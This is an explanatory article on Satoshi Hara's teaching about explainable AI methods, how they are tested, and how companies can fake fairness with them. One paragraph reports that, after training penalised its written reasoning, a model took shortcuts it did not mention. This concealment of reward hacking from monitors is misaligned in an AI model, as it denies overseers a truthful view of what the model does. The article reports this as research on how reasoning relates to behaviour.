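# Satoshi Hara's Japanese tutorials and talks on explainable AI and its pitfalls

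## Who Satoshi Hara is and what his tutorials teach

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that gives people information about why a model made a prediction, in addition to the prediction itself. It is needed for black-box models, whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Satoshi Hara, a Japanese machine learning researcher, has worked on explanation methods for much of his career and also teaches them in slides, talks and survey articles, many of them in Japanese. He presents the methods and then asks whether anyone should believe the explanations they produce. He distinguishes between what he calls technical reliability, which is whether the methods give valid explanations, and social reliability, which is whether introducing explanations can harm society, for example because somebody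 uses them to deceive.

Hara studied at Waseda University and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and spent 2010 to 2013 at Osaka University's graduate school of engineering. He then spent three years at IBM Research Tokyo and a year and a half at the National Institute of Informatics. He returned to Osaka as an assistant professor in September 2017, became an associate professor in 2020, and left in April 2024. He has been a professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo since May 2024, according to his staff profile there, *原 聡*. Besides explainable AI, he is interested in tools for people who are not machine learning experts and in using AI to improve scientific measurement, according to the university's flyer for a lunchtime talk to colleagues, *機械学習・AIをもっと手軽に便利に* (2025; roughly, "Making machine learning and AI easier and handier").

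### The talks and articles

In 2021 Hara spoke at NeurIPS Meetup Japan, a local event linked to one of the largest machine learning conferences. The talk has a Japanese counterpart, 「“機械学習の説明”の信頼性」, or "The reliability of 'explanations of machine learning'". Another set of slides surveys user experiments, in which researchers give people explanations and measure the effect. Hara uploads his slides to SlideShare.

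On 17 June 2022, Hara gave a twenty-minute invited talk at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), in a session on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. In the abstract, *Explanation in Machine Learning and Its Reliability*, Hara (2022) writes that research on explanations has become very active and that recent work has exposed problems with the explanations themselves. He puts the word "explanation" in quotation marks almost throughout the abstract and in the Japanese slide title, which suits this message.

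The most recent item is *Explainable AI and Its Reliability* (Hara, 2025), a twelve-page article in Ouyou toukeigaku, the journal of the Japanese Society of Applied Statistics.

### A patient who asks why

Hara's example of the underlying problem is a patient. A diagnostic model takes the patient's data and returns "you are sick", and the patient asks why. The model has nothing to add, because a prediction is all it outputs. (A doctor who gave the same curt verdict could at least go on talking.)

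Hara describes the same problem more generally in *機械学習モデルとユーザのコミュニケーション* ("Communication between machine learning models and users"), the closing report on a publicly funded project he ran from December 2020 to March 2024. Models sometimes make mistakes, he writes, and users of a black box can't work out why a mistake happened or how to fix it, so they come to suspect that the model's criteria are wrong altogether. He defines an explanation as additional information, supplied along with a prediction, that supports the prediction. This is a modest definition, because information can support a prediction in a user's eyes without reflecting how the model arrived at it. Most of the problems Hara describes in his talks come from that gap.

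Hara sees explanation as information passing from the model to the user. He also wanted information to pass the other way, so that users could change model behaviour they dislike, which he calls correction. He had less success with correction. Attempts often made the model less accurate or changed its behaviour far more than the user wanted, and Hara estimated that practical methods would take several years to a decade.

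One way to avoid the black-box problem is to use a model simple enough for people to read, so that the model is its own explanation. *「なぜ？」に答える説明可能AI* (2020) ("Explainable AI that answers 'why?'"), published in the Japanese corporate research bulletin ARC Watching, describes two cases from May 2020 that show how this differs from explaining a black box. A Microsoft tool detected people abusing an airline's loyalty points and reported which input data had most influenced each detection. A team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China used three blood measurements and a flowchart to predict deaths among COVID-19 patients ten days ahead, with an accuracy above 97%. A doctor can check a patient against the flowchart by hand, but someone reading a list of influential inputs can't see the model and has to trust both the list and the model.

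When a separate method produces such a report after training, the report is a post-hoc explanation. The main kinds compute quite different things.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the parts of an input that a method scores as important to the prediction. In the basic version for images, the input is a picture x together with the class to explain, say "lapwing" (a kind of plover). The classifier assigns the class a score S(x), and the method computes the gradient of that score with respect to the input. For each pixel i this gives

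M_i = | ∂S(x) / ∂x_i |

which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Neural network software already computes derivatives of this sort during training, so one backward pass through the network delivers the whole map. The user sees the picture with a layer of colour on top, bright where M_i is large. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced these maps for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

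The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, and a feature can matter a great deal even when tiny changes to it do nothing. In an invented example, a model's sickness score rises with a blood marker until the marker reaches 10, then stays flat. For a patient whose marker is at 30, the derivative is zero, so the map doesn't highlight the marker even though the high reading is the reason for the diagnosis. Researchers have proposed several fixes. One averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and another adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. These methods can give different maps for the same prediction, so the user has to choose between them.

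### Local surrogates

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a black-box model. A local surrogate imitates the black box only near one input. The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016 as *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. By September 2021 the paper was famous enough in Japan to get a short guide in a series of five-minute readings, *5分で分かる!? 有名論文ナナメ読み*.

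LIME needs one input x and the ability to query the black box f. It never looks inside f, so it also works on models whose owners keep them secret. The method makes many altered versions z of the input, asks the black box for a prediction on each, and then looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ_z π_x(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

The squared term is the disagreement between surrogate and black box at z. The weight π_x(z) shrinks with the distance D between z and the original input, usually as exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ), so that close neighbours count for much and distant ones for almost nothing. The width σ fixes how large the neighbourhood is. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many features a linear model may use. For a linear surrogate the user sees a short list of features with a positive or negative number beside each. (For text and images, g works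 on a simplified description of the input that records which words or patches are present, and the altered versions leave some of them out.)

A small loan case shows the arithmetic. All the numbers are invented for illustration. An applicant earns 4 million yen a year and owes 2 million. The bank's black box gives her an approval score of 0.40, and the bank lends only at 0.50 or above. She asks why she failed. Let a difference of one million yen in either figure count as a distance of 1, and choose σ so that the weight is 1 at distance 0, one half at distance 1 and one sixteenth at distance 2. Query the black box on the applicant herself and four near neighbours:

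| Income (million yen) | Debt (million yen) | Weight | Black-box score | Surrogate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 |

The last column comes from the linear model that minimises the weighted squared error (with only two features there is no need for the penalty):

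g = 0.40 + 0.125 × (income − 4) − 0.175 × (debt − 2)

The neighbours are placed symmetrically around the applicant, so each coefficient is easy to check by hand. The income coefficient is half the difference between the scores at 5 million and 3 million yen, (0.55 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.125. The applicant learns that earning a million yen more would add about 12.5 points out of 100 to her score, and that owing a million yen less would add about 17.5. Paying off a million yen should therefore raise her score above the bank's threshold, and the black box's score for that case, 0.55, is above it.

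If we add a sixth query, for somebody who earns 8 million and owes 2 million, the black box might return 0.60, because income stops helping much at that level. The surrogate would have predicted 0.90. The sixth point hardly matters under the original weights. It lies at distance 4, so its weight is about 0.000015 and the income coefficient stays at 0.125. But if the neighbourhood is so wide that all six points count equally, the coefficient falls to about 0.06. The explanation then gives income about half its former importance, although the applicant and the bank's model haven't changed. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The difference comes from the neighbourhood's width, which somebody had to choose, and an applicant who sees only the finished list can't tell that anyone chose it.

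### Similar examples

A similarity-based explanation shows the user training examples that the model treats as similar to the input. In Hara's example, a model labels a photograph "lapwing", and the user sees other photographs of lapwings from the training data. Someone who knows nothing about birds can compare the pictures and judge whether the label is reasonable, without interpreting a heatmap or a coefficient.

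Everything depends on how the method measures similarity. Comparing raw pixels would ignore the model altogether. The measure that came out best in Hara's research on the subject, with Kazuaki Hanawa, Sho Yokoi and Kentaro Inui, uses gradients again, though different ones from those in a saliency map. It starts from the loss ℓ, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters instead of the input. Each example then has a long list of numbers attached to it that tells in which direction, and how strongly, the example would push the parameters if the model trained on it. The similarity between an input z and a training example z′ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

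GC(z, z′) = ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩ / ( ‖∇ℓ(z)‖ · ‖∇ℓ(z′)‖ )

Two examples are similar on this measure when they would push the model in the same direction. The method computes the score for every training example and shows the user the highest-scoring ones.

Hara reports that the plain inner product of the gradients did poorly and that dividing it by their lengths, which gives the cosine, improved the results greatly. An invented example with two parameters shows why it might. The input has the gradient (1, 1), and two training examples have the gradients (2, 2) and (10, 0). Only the first points in the same direction as the input. The inner products are 4 and 10, so the second example ranks higher because its gradient is longer. The cosines are 1 and about 0.71, so the first ranks higher. In Hara's own demonstration, the pictures that the cosine measure picked for a picture of a bird were also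 of birds, and they matched its species and the way it was facing.

The measure requires a lot of computation because it needs a gradient for each training example, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Hara considered it ready for use where enough computing power is available, but for very large neural networks it needs an enormous amount of memory, and he expected convenient approximations to take a few more years.

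### Simple models that stand in for a whole model

LIME explains one decision, but a regulator or a bank's risk department may want to know how the model behaves across all applicants. That requires a surrogate that imitates the black box everywhere. The method takes the black box and a set of data, and looks for a small model that agrees with the black box on as much of the data as possible. The user sees this small model, which is typically a short set of rules or a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions).

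Hara's own contribution here concerns tree ensembles, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. A single tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and gives each box a prediction, which is easy to read. A hundred trees together are hard to read because their cuts overlap and divide the space into many more boxes. An ensemble that cuts income at 50 different thresholds and debt at another 50 divides the plane into 51 × 51 = 2,601 rectangles, and real models use far more than two features.

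In *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, Hara and Kohei Hayashi (2018) look for a way to divide the inputs into far fewer boxes than the ensemble does while keeping the predictions close to the ensemble's. They treat this as statistical model selection. The fit rewards agreement with the ensemble, and a complexity penalty removes boxes that contribute too little, so the final number of boxes depends partly on the data. The result is a short list of rules of the form "if income is above this and debt below that, predict approval".

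A short list of rules cannot reproduce thousands of boxes exactly, so the rules and the ensemble will disagree about some applicants, and for them the explanation is false. Several short lists may also fit about equally well but give different explanations. This makes it possible to choose a misleading explanation that presents an unfair model as fair, which is called fairwashing.

Even when a decision tree is the model itself and not an explanation of a black box, Hara points out, removing one example from the training data may lead the standard algorithm to grow a tree with a very different structure. Anyone who had read the first tree as a finding about the world would then have to reconsider. The algorithm picks the best available question at each branching point, so when two questions are nearly tied, a trivial change in the data can reverse their ranking and change everything further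 down the tree. In work published in 2023, Hara and Yuichi Yoshida made the choice random, with better questions more likely to be picked. Removing an example then shifts the probabilities only slightly, and they showed both in theory and in experiments that this makes the learning more stable.

### From methods to evaluation to attacks

Hara's 2021 slides divide the history of the field into three stages, whose order also explains how his talks are structured. First, the number of methods grew rapidly. Researchers then began to evaluate the methods, and after that came attacks, which use the explanation itself to mislead people. Evaluation concerns technical reliability, while attacks mostly concern social reliability.

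Hara's own publications follow roughly the same path. His method for tree ensembles dates from the years of growth. Both later stages appear in his 2021 papers. The study with Hanawa and colleagues compared ways of measuring similarity, and another, with Ulrich Aïvodji, Hiromi Arai and Sébastien Gambs, was about the risk of fairwashing. The stages overlap more than a timeline suggests. Hara was still working on new techniques in 2023, and from April 2020 to March 2024 he held an early-career grant at Osaka for using explanations to build better models. The grant was worth 4.16 million yen, according to KAKEN's *Explanation-guided Machine Learning Model Development*, an entry in the Japanese database of public research grants.

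The 2025 article in Ouyou toukeigaku, written for statisticians, follows the same order. Hara begins with the black box, reviews the main approaches to explanation, and then turns to research on whether they are reliable. In the abstract, he writes cautiously that explanation methods "may not always be reliable". He was hardly bolder in the 2022 abstract, where he wrote that recent research had revealed problems with reliability. He doesn't tell people to stop using explanations in either abstract.

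## How the talks test whether an explanation is valid

Hara distinguishes two senses in which an explanation can be valid. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it makes sense to the person who receives it. Suppose a model classifies patients as sick because of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of every image. Most doctors would accept a heatmap that highlights a shadow on the lung, even though it would be unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, which a doctor might well mistake for a software fault.

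Hara argues that nobody can measure faithfulness or plausibility directly. Measuring faithfulness would mean comparing the explanation with how the model actually reached its output, but anyone who had a readable account of that wouldn't need the explanation. Engineers can look up every number inside their own neural network, but they lack a correct summary of those millions of numbers to compare the explanation with. Plausibility depends on the reader, and there is no universal standard for what readers will accept. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a good explanation has to fit what the recipient already believes and wants to do, so a developer looking for bugs and an applicant who was refused a loan need different explanations.

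Hara's substitute is the sanity check, in which the tester picks a condition that any good explanation must meet and checks only that. Failing counts against a method, but passing is very weak evidence that the method is good. For example, a worthless method could use the model's parameters to seed a random number generator and then paint random dots on the picture. Different models would get different dots, so the method would pass any test that only requires the explanation to depend on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features, likewise treats such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

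### Scrambling the model

The best-known sanity check comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters. If someone overwrites the parameters with random numbers, a map that really explains the network should change. Their model parameter randomization test works like this:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
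2. Replace the parameters of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Carry on downwards, layer by layer, until nothing that the network learned is left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by checking whether both rank the pixels in the same order.

In another version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They ran the test on several networks, from small classifiers of handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs.

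The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers destroyed. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner and more attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, failed for the same reason.

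The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input, was less clear-cut and depended on whether one looked at the picture or at the signs of the scores. A viewer could still make out the bird in the map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, lost their relation to the original almost immediately.

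The paper also describes a test in which the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network had learned no real relationship between images and labels, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. Its output looks a lot like a saliency map, and people find it convincing because they expect the evidence for a bird to be in its outline.

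### What the critics found

Critics have since challenged almost every part of this test except the idea behind it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. The two maps will then look alike even though the explanation method works correctly.

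Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Maps from an untrained network marked both halves. Maps from the trained network marked the espresso, with both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. Both methods therefore pass the test on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the condition is too weak to separate the methods people use.

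Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, did more damage. They showed that noise scores well. A common way of comparing two maps A and B is the structural similarity index (SSIM), and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, two smooth maps with a covariance of 0.5 get about 0.50. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero and get about 0.005, which under this test is an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to being messy.

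Their other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the layers above them can't make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones. A faithful explanation should change very little when the model has barely changed.

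I find this the most serious of the objections, because it affects failures as well as passes.

A sanity check is useful only if good methods reliably pass it, and a good method can do badly on this one. Binder and colleagues also ran another test, in which they blurred the patches of an image that a method marked as important and tracked the model's confidence. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. But that doesn't fully vindicate it. Nie and colleagues, whose theoretical work Adebayo and colleagues cite, found that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, roughly as an edge detector would.

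Two of Binder's co-authors then helped to repair the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two versions. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method gains less from being messy. On one network this narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM, a modest change. The other version drops the comparison of maps. It measures the disorder (entropy) ξ of the original map e and of the map ê from a completely scrambled network, and computes

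(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

A scrambled network gives nearly random answers, so its map should be more disordered and the score should be positive. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods this way and found that none was consistently best. They concluded that all ten did poorly in absolute terms.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, but more carefully. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the criticism, while *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the layer-by-layer scrambling but leaves out SSIM because of Binder's results. The choice of similarity score can still decide the outcome. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its scrambled version. That looks like a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close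 to the 0.10 expected by chance.

### Same class, same subclass

Hara's own work on testing concerns explanations that show similar training examples. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, applies three sanity checks to 14 similarity measures. It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021.

To test faithfulness, they adapted the randomization test. They ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialized one, and required the two rankings to have little in common. Binder's objection about partly randomized networks doesn't apply, because the second model was entirely random. The objection about noise still applies, because a measure that ranked examples at random would pass the test.

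The other two checks concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the most similar training example must belong to the class that the model predicted. Users have reason to distrust a model that calls a picture a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog, even if the prediction is right. A random ranking would fail this test about nine times in ten on a dataset with ten classes of equal size.

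The identical subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly sorted a dataset's original classes into two groups, A and B, and trained the model to tell only A from B. The most similar example then had to share the input's original class. If the groups were animals and vehicles, a frog would be a poor reason for calling a cat an animal, although some users might accept it. Random sorting keeps a measure from gaining an advantage by happening to suit one particular grouping.

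The experiments covered two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR10), two text datasets (TREC and AGNews) and two datasets of tables (Vehicle and Segment), with logistic regression and deep neural networks as the models. For each test the researchers trained a model ten times and drew 500 test inputs each time. The 14 measures consisted of distance, cosine and dot product, each applied to the raw input, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers, plus five measures that use gradients. These are some of the average success rates:

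| Similarity measure | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

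The influence function, a well-known measure, estimates how much worse the model would do on the input if a given training example had been missing. It may still be a sensible way to estimate this, but the examples it picks don't closely resemble the input.

The large gap between the top two rows comes from the lengths of the gradients, because the dot product grows with length and the cosine divides it out. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training pictures had extremely long gradients, and that the unnormalised measures returned those same pictures for inputs of all classes. They also tried normalising the other gradient measures. According to Hara's closing report, the normalised versions did about as well as the gradient cosine but no better, so he recommends the cosine, which is simpler.

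The 0.996 needs some care. For logistic regression, the paper shows that the gradient cosine splits into two factors:

cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the error vector, the predicted probabilities minus the label written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog. An input labelled cat, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example labelled dog, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, has r′ = (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and the dot product of r and r′ is −0.11. This dot product is never negative when two examples have the same label. The measure therefore uses the training label, which the hidden-layer measures do not, and this gives it an advantage in a test of whether labels match.

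The subclass test is fairer because the label no longer reveals the answer. Hanawa and colleagues checked that the error vectors alone do no better than chance on it. The gradient cosine still scores highest, but its lead of 0.753 to 0.738 is small given how much results varied between datasets and models. The runner-up, however, failed the randomization test because its rankings on MNIST and Vehicle stayed too similar when the model was random. The gradient cosine did well on all three tests, which is a good argument for using it. Hanawa and colleagues don't go as far as calling it faithful, and they describe the tests as covering only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility.

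### Faithfulness measures that disagree

Other researchers try to quantify faithfulness by hiding the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important and measuring how far the model's confidence drops. In *XAIにおける忠実性評価手法の考察* ("A study of methods for evaluating faithfulness in XAI"), Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2023) found nine such measures in language-processing papers from 2020 to 2022, and no agreement on which to use. Half of the 22 relevant papers evaluated faithfulness, using whichever measure the researchers preferred.

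The team trained three models to sort news articles into four topics, explained the predictions with five methods, scored the explanations on all nine measures and calculated the correlations between the measures. Four measures, all of which involve hiding the most important words, correlated strongly with one another for every model and explanation method. The other five didn't correlate strongly with those four or with one another.

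The measures can disagree when either of two words is enough for the model. Suppose a sports article contains both "striker" and "goalkeeper", and an explanation marks only "striker". If a tester hides "striker", the model still answers "sports", so the explanation looks unfaithful. If the tester hides everything except "striker", the model again answers "sports", so the explanation looks excellent. Makino and colleagues recommend using several measures together, but they couldn't say which ones. Their test set had only 100 articles, so the exact correlations matter less than the finding that measures with the same name can disagree this much.

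Image researchers have the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that these scores depend on the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. If a hospital compared two explanation methods, switching from grey patches to blurred ones could change which method scored higher.

### Explanations and the people who read them

The identical class test estimates plausibility without user experiments, which Hara covers in a separate set of slides. In his closing report, he writes that several studies have already shown that explanations, and the chance to correct a model, help build users' trust. His paper with Hanawa mentions an example from 2003 in which people shown similar cases tended to have more confidence in predictions than people shown a list of contributing features.

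But more confidence in a model is an improvement only if it is justified. Martens and colleagues cite two experiments on how people use explanations. In *Does Explainable AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan and colleagues found that people decided more accurately when they saw an AI's prediction, but found no clear further benefit from an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the inner workings of a simple model that predicted apartment prices. This made people better at guessing the model's predictions but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

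The effect of explanations on people's trust in an AI may also depend on how complex the task is, as Maehigashi, Kikuchi and Yamada found in a Japanese experiment, *Influence of using XAI on trust* (2023). A result from an easy task may therefore not carry over to a hard one. Slides for a talk at the 2024 JSAI conference still listed as an open question what kind of explanation would win users' trust.

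A language model's written reasoning can also be plausible without being faithful, though Hara does not make this comparison. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers take the text as an explanation. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have reassured anyone who read only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

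## How the talks warn that explanations can be used to deceive

The weak methods in the previous section mislead people by accident, but Hara's other concern, social reliability, is about people who mislead on purpose. In his example, a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because of her gender. When she asks why, the bank tells her that her income is too low. She can't see the model, and low income is a common reason for refusing a loan, so she has no grounds for a complaint.

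Hara asks who would gain from a deceptive explanation, when they would use it, and why researchers should study it. The company that runs the model gains, because it would otherwise have to answer for the decision. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which Hara co-wrote, describes a hypothetical company that fears an audit of its model and prepares an explanation to show the auditor. It also notes that European data protection rules call for explanations but don't specify what makes one valid, which leaves the choice to the company. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adds that companies may choose explanations to raise profits or to act on their own beliefs. Engineers who debug their own firm's model don't have these motives to deceive.

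A lender may be able to mislead an applicant without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a lender tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds, which seems to confirm the explanation. But the model would also have accepted her the first time if she had been a man, and the lender didn't tell her that.

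Standard tools can produce many different explanations to choose from. Goethals and colleagues compared the explanations that several algorithms generated for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Only one explanation included a change to the applicant's sex. A bank that used any of the other algorithms would have given a technically correct explanation that didn't mention sex.

### What a fairness score measures

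The papers Hara presents are about claims of fairness, and the usual measure in them is demographic parity. A model satisfies it when it gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group. The size of a violation is

gap = | P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman) |

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The gap in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is 40/60, or 67%, so the bank would fail.

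Demographic parity ignores whether the applicants could repay, so a gap doesn't prove discrimination by itself. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes it as the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the outcomes.

Hara co-wrote all three papers he presents. The 2019 paper, *Fairwashing*, showed that a company can systematically find simple explanations that agree closely with an unfair model but look considerably fairer than it. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations often keep working for new people and updated models. It also found that one can estimate the risk from how fair an explanation could look while still imitating the model well. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) found that a company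 can publish a fair-looking selection of its decisions that outsiders can hardly distinguish from an honest sample.

### Why a company's own evidence is weak

Suppose the bank offers a short list of rules as a surrogate for its model. The rules approve 52 of the men and 48 of the women, a gap of 0.04. They may disagree with the model about only 16 people, 8 men whom the model approved and 8 women whom it refused. The bank can then truthfully report that its explanation matches the model for 184 of 200 applicants, or 92%. That sounds like a good explanation, but the 16 applicants on whom the rules and the model disagree account for most of the model's discrimination.

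The figures are similar on real datasets. In the 2021 experiments, explanations with less than half the model's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 92% of cases in American census data, 96% in a Portuguese bank's marketing data and 90% in Taiwanese credit card data. On criminal records from Florida, the figure was 81%. Testing a tailored explanation on people the company didn't have in mind would not reliably catch it, because agreement on a second group was about as high. An auditor would learn more by asking for the range of fairness among all the explanations that fit about equally well. If the range is wide, the auditor can learn little about the model from the one the company chose to show.

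A published fairness score is even weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether the company ran the auditing tool on its real decisions or changed the result afterwards.

Publishing some of the decisions lets outsiders recalculate the score, but the bank still chooses which decisions to publish. Outsiders might notice a crude selection because of its odd mix of ages or postcodes, but a careful selection can avoid such signs. In experiments by Fukuchi and colleagues, even a checker with an independent sample from the same population had trouble detecting one. An honest bank might publish the same kind of explanation, score and dataset, so the public can't use any of them to tell whether a bank is honest.

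### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who questions the model directly no longer depends on the company's selection, but the company may give the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised March 2026) shows that an auditor who relies only on an interface run by the company can't detect this, however many questions the auditor asks, because real answers that pass the fairness test look the same as ones made up for the audit.

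They propose comparing the interface with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The match can be imperfect. In a simulation on census data, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor also has to estimate the error rate of the matching independently, because a company that supplied the estimate could pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

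Auditors can also collect their own examples with known correct answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved in 2025 that these examples must stay secret, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Secrecy is awkward for regulators, who often have to announce an audit in advance and may prefer to use public data.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on more than a thousand small models and varied the information the detectors were given. For estimating a fairness gap, more queries and more computing power helped most, and access to the model's internals added little. For spotting answers that the developer had swapped, the internals mattered most. A detector given only yes-or-no predictions did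 no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the average to about 0.69. The reason is that changing a yes to a no is easy, but faking all the internal calculations that should have led to the no is much harder. This probably also holds for a bank's models, though the exact figures won't, because the study used toy models with five inputs each.

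Companies rarely give outsiders that much access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 security breach by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers had six days at the company's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation was about security, but a fairness auditor working under the same terms could not have ruled out much.

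The company can also change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. Let N be the number of people whose decisions a company could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of decisions the auditor checked, and s the size of the larger group. If the company has to keep only the checked decisions unchanged, it can widen the gap by at least

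(N − B) / s

as long as N is larger than B. Scale the bank up to 5,000 men and 5,000 women, with the same approval rates. It could widen the gap by approving the 2,000 men it had refused and refusing the 2,000 women it had approved, so N is 4,000. An auditor who checks 500 well-chosen decisions leaves room for an increase of 3,500/5,000 = 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90. No bank would go that far, because it would be lending to every man who asked. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary models, the increase was smaller, and larger audits reduced it further without removing it. An audit therefore needs follow-up checks on the model that is actually in use.

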